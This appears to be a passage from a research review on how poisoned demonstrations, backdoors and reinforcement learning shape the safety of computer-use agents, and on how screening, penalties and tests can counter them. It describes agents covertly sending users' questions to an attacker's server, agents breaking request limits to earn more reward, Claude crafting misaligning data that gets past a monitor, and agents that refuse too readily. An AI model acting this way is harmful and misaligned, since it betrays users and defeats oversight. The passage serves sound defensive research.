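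In one run with Qwen, the model never contacted the server in the first 144 RL steps, but did so in nearly every attempt by step 300. With the batch size Lai and colleagues list for this model, 144 steps amount to about 9,200 attempts, so the initial rate was probably below 0.03%. At 0.03%, 500 tests before RL would have an 86% chance of missing the behaviour. However, a second checkpoint trained on fewer poisoned examples never developed the behaviour in 600 steps, so some planted habits are too weak for RL to reinforce.

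The KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.04, didn't prevent the change either. If the penalty is measured against the starting checkpoint, the single-step formula given earlier implies that an action with a probability of 0.0003 becomes the more likely choice once it earns 0.04 × ln(1/0.0003), or about 0.32, more reward than the alternative. Using a server easily earns that much more when it turns a wrong answer into a right one.

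Lai and colleagues also used the server's replies to teach Qwen new habits. When the replies recommended one brand of 3D printer, Qwen mentioned the brand in 68% of its answers to new questions, up from 7%, even when it didn't contact the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the recommendation, so its earlier safety training blocked this part of the attack, but that training didn't stop it from sending users' questions to the server.

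Their account of when this happens also applies to habits learned by accident. RL should strengthen a behaviour that earns more reward than the alternatives, suppress one that earns less, and not amplify one that is unrelated to reward. Paying without asking could fall into any of these groups, depending on how the checker scores it.

### Poisoned demonstrations for visual and robot agents

Small numbers of poisoned demonstrations can also plant backdoors in vision-based agents. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) replaced five of 500 demonstrations for a simulated robot arm with ones that show a different task when a trigger is present. *VisualTrap* (2025) targets grounding in interface agents. When the trigger is on the screen, the poisoned model clicks on it instead of the intended element, with an average success rate of 90%. The backdoor remained effective after fine-tuning on clean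 data. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) reports similarly persistent backdoors in robot policies. These backdoors are placed in parts of the model that later fine-tuning hardly changes.

The later training in *VisualTrap* and *Inject Once Survive Later* was supervised, so their results don't show what online RL would do. The outcome would probably depend on whether the trigger appears during RL. If it did, clicks on the wrong element would fail. With a hijack rate of 90% and correct clicks otherwise, 57% of groups of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures, which RL could learn from. If the trigger never appeared, the reward would not discourage the backdoor.

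### Harmful data that looks harmless

Developers can remove demonstrations that show an agent doing something wrong, but some training data passes on a trait without showing it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), for example, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers sometimes developed a preference for cats too, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes. That paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. The effect also requires the teacher and student to start from the same model.

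Because this transfer needs a shared starting model, demonstrations from an unrelated, stronger model pose less risk. The risk would be greatest when an agent trains on its own successes, or on those of an earlier version of itself, as in UI-TARS-2's repeated rounds. This is an inference from text models, and these experiments did not test whether caution or carelessness about payments passes on this way. However, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes poisoned examples that worked across different models and resisted strong filters, though not for every trait the researchers tried.

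Adding clean data doesn't always help. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without that instruction, the student gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

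They explain this with a regression model, and a small example shows the idea. Let a linear model predict the trait from two features, the task (writing numbers) with strength 3 and the trigger (the name) with strength 1. In the poisoned data both are always present and the trait has the value 1, so the weights must satisfy

$$3w_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{trigger}} = 1$$

Regularisation favours the smallest weights that fit, $w_{\text{task}} = 0.3$ and $w_{\text{trigger}} = 0.1$, so the name alone contributes only 0.1 on an unrelated question. Clean examples contain the task without the name and have a trait value of 0. Fitting them as well forces $w_{\text{task}}$ to 0 and $w_{\text{trigger}}$ to 1, so the trait then depends only on the name.

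Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with harmful behaviour. After training on examples of cheating under a prompt that asked for it, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, close to its rate before this training. Training on a mixture with 80% clean examples under a normal prompt raised the rate to 16% when the cheating prompt was present. By contrast, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that replacing up to half of the bad responses under such a prompt with clean ones weakened the unwanted behaviour in every setup.

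This suggests checking what the careless demonstrations have in common, including who made them. Suppose one supplier's recordings all skip the payment question and show the same desktop background. Adding careful recordings with other backgrounds could teach the agent to skip the question only on that desktop, while careful recordings with the same background should stop it from associating that background with skipping. Clarke and colleagues worked with small models and didn't run RL afterwards, so this remains untested for agents.

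Screening can also fail against data written to evade it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude produce training data meant to misalign a small research model and get past a monitor much like Anthropic's own. Claude could practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, succeeded, mostly by putting the behaviour into fiction and role-play. The experiment was designed to favour the attacker, and an ordinary supplier of demonstrations wouldn't be able to practise against the monitor.

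### Losing caution during reinforcement learning

The opposite risk is that SFT teaches an agent to be careful and RL for task success then makes it careless again. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3.5-9B, which worked from screenshots. The SFT data contained 2,199 demonstrations of ordinary tasks, 460 in which the agent avoids a hazard, such as a fake website, and then finishes the task, and 81 refusals. GRPO then trained the model only on ordinary tasks, with a reward for completing them.

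The table shows OSWorld success and the share of attacks avoided on OS-BLIND, where harmless-looking instructions lead to harm in context. Both are percentages.

| Training | OSWorld | Attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.8 | 5.0 |
| SFT on ordinary tasks | 49.0 | 6.7 |
| SFT on ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2 | 13.0 |
| SFT on ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5 | 67.7 |
| SFT on all three | 49.7 | 66.3 |
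| The same, then RL | 54.2 | 64.3 |

RL lowered attack avoidance by only 2 points, so most of the agent's caution remained. Nearly all of that caution came from the 81 refusals, which make up 3% of the demonstrations. But the test counts any unsuccessful attack as avoided, whether the agent refused, found a safe route or failed, so an agent that refuses too readily would also score well. When Kang and colleagues replaced the hazard demonstrations with more refusals, attack avoidance stayed at 66.7% but OSWorld success fell to 43.2%.

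The RL stage also had a low learning rate, a fifteenth of the SFT stage's, and its tasks gave the agent no reason to take risks. Longer training could remove more of the unsafe behaviour. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports improvements in alignment from automated research, but notes that the company didn't test whether they would persist after extensive RL on other tasks.

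Agents lose caution much faster when breaking a rule earns more reward. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, using text and tools, on jobs it could complete with its own computing and a limited number of requests to an outside service. The instructions stated the limit, but the software allowed more requests, which produced more useful work and more reward. Shen compared RL on task reward alone with RL that also subtracted 1 from the reward for any attempt in which the agent broke a rule.

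| Result in 48 attempts per condition | Original model | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the limit and earned more than any rule-abiding attempt could | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Broke the limit at all | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Completed the task within the limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done when the limit was higher (maximum 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Nobody had planted the violations, and the reward measured real work accurately but didn't include the limit. Even when such tasks made up only a quarter of the training data, the agent broke the limit for extra reward in 97.9% of attempts after 128 updates.

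Kang's and Shen's results are compatible. In Kang's experiment, RL never rewarded the agent for ignoring a hazard, so the agent mostly stayed cautious. Shen's agent got more reward by breaking the rule, so RL taught it to do so. But Shen's model had no separate SFT stage on careful demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show how well caution learned in such a stage would have held up under RL.

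### Screening the demonstrations

General safety filters are designed to detect harmful text, but an agent's mistakes are usually in its actions. Lai and colleagues ran Llama Guard, a model that flags harmful content, on 409 attempts from the Claude Haiku run. It flagged 13, none of which was a call to the attacker's server. A language model told to find suspicious behaviour did little better, with one correct flag out of 22. These tests used attempts from RL, but the filters would have the same problem with demonstrations.

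Checks on specific actions are more promising. For their hazard demonstrations, Kang and colleagues used software to inspect the environment after every step and reject any attempt that triggered the hazard, even if the agent later repaired the damage. A developer could likewise search recordings for payments made without asking first. Such checks find known kinds of carelessness, but they can't find a trait that the actions don't show. Kang and colleagues also didn't measure how much the step-by-step check improved the trained agent.

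### Rewards that count side effects

Shen's penalty is the best-tested remedy for behaviour that task success rewards. It works in principle only if it exceeds what the agent gains by breaking the rule:

$$\lambda > V_{\text{violating}} - V_{\text{compliant}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty, and the two values are the highest rewards the agent can get with and without breaking the rule. In the payment example with MobileRL's bonus, skipping the question increases the reward by 0.09, so a penalty of 0.1 would be enough if the checker detected every case. If it detected only a third of them, the penalty would have to exceed 0.27.

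When the instructions allowed more requests, the agent used the extra allowance in 93.8% of attempts, so the penalty hadn't just taught it to make fewer requests. But the penalty only partly repaired the behaviour when Shen added it after the agent had learned to break the limit, so it belongs in the reward from the first RL update.

The checker must also cover the whole attempt, because an agent can break a rule and then restore the screen to its earlier state. A check for lasting changes would have caught the web agents that edited a shared homepage to save clicks. In Lai and colleagues' case, the unwanted action was a connection to an unknown server. Developers can block such connections by restricting network access during RL.

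### Safety tasks during reinforcement learning

A penalty has no effect on situations that never arise in training. RL therefore also needs tasks where the agent can be careless, such as pages with misleading instructions or permission requests that the task doesn't require. Each task should have a safe way to finish, and some should look risky but be harmless, or the agent may learn to refuse everything.

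Such training can carry over to new tasks. Shen trained one agent with the penalty and one without it on repairing and certifying software, then tested both on dividing up resources. The agent trained with the penalty gained by breaking rules in 27.4% of attempts, compared with 45.2% for the other agent. The safer agent was still far from reliable on a kind of task it hadn't practised.

The closest evidence from visual agents concerns robustness. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, added pop-ups, misplaced clicks and frozen screens to phone tasks and trained agents using GRPO with and without them. Agents trained with these disturbances largely overcame problems that last one step, such as an unexpected pop-up, but improved little on those that last several steps, such as loops. Task success already rewards closing a pop-up, because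 doing so helps the agent complete its task. The agent would need a separate penalty or reward to learn to decline an unnecessary permission request, since declining doesn't help it complete the task.

### Tests before and after the handover

Success rates can hide unsafe behaviour. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) changed the environment of ordinary desktop tasks so that the usual route would break a safety constraint but a safe route remained. A computer-use agent completed all 45 tasks, 37.8% of them unsafely, so a checker that looked only at completion would have passed every one. Adding a separate model to review actions before the agent carried them out reduced unsafe completions only to 33.3%.

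Running the same tests on the starting checkpoint and the RL-trained agent shows which stage caused a problem. Kang and colleagues did this for attack avoidance, and Lai and colleagues did it for contact with the server. A useful test pairs each risky task with a similar harmless one, as *SEAM* does, and records whether the agent refused, finished safely or failed.

Testing before RL can't replace testing afterwards, because a behaviour too rare to detect beforehand may become common during training. Repeating the tests during RL would catch this sooner. So would counting unusual actions in the rollouts, which takes little extra work. Neither will reveal a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know. On prompts without the trigger, Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents ran the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts and did ordinary tasks about as well as unpoisoned agents.
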